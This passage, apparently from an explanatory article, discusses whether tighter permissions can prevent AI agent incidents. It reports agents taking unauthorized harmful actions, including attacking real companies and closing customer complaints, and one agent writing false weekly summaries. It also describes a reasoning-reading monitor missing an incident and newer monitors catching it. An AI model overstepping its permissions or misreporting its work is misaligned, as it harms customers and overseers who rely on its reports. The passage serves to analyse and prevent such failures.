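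### Would tighter permissions be enough?

An engineer might repeat the earlier objection that a company only needs to fix the control, here by removing the agent's permission to change a complaint's status. Anthropic's conclusion about its incidents supports this, since closing the internet connection would have prevented all four, even if no one knew what biased reasoning was.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, disagrees. She told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes. This is a serious concern for a laboratory that trains agents to hack, but less urgent for the furniture company, whose complaints agent is unlikely to break into the ticketing software. The company should certainly remove the permission.

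But the agent also wrote false weekly summaries, which required no special permission because writing summaries was part of its job. The reasoning that leads a model to misbehave can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, one that reads the model's reasoning missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behavior.

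Similar incidents can also need different fixes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real because it assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so clearer instructions would probably have helped. They would have helped less with Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was plainest.

Changing a permission also protects only the company that does it, while a better model helps every customer. In Anthropic's replication of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The researchers found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. They never found a single root cause, even with full access to the models and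 training data. A company that sends a developer its transcripts therefore shouldn't expect an explanation of why its agent closed the complaints, though the developer may be able to make the next model less likely to do the same.
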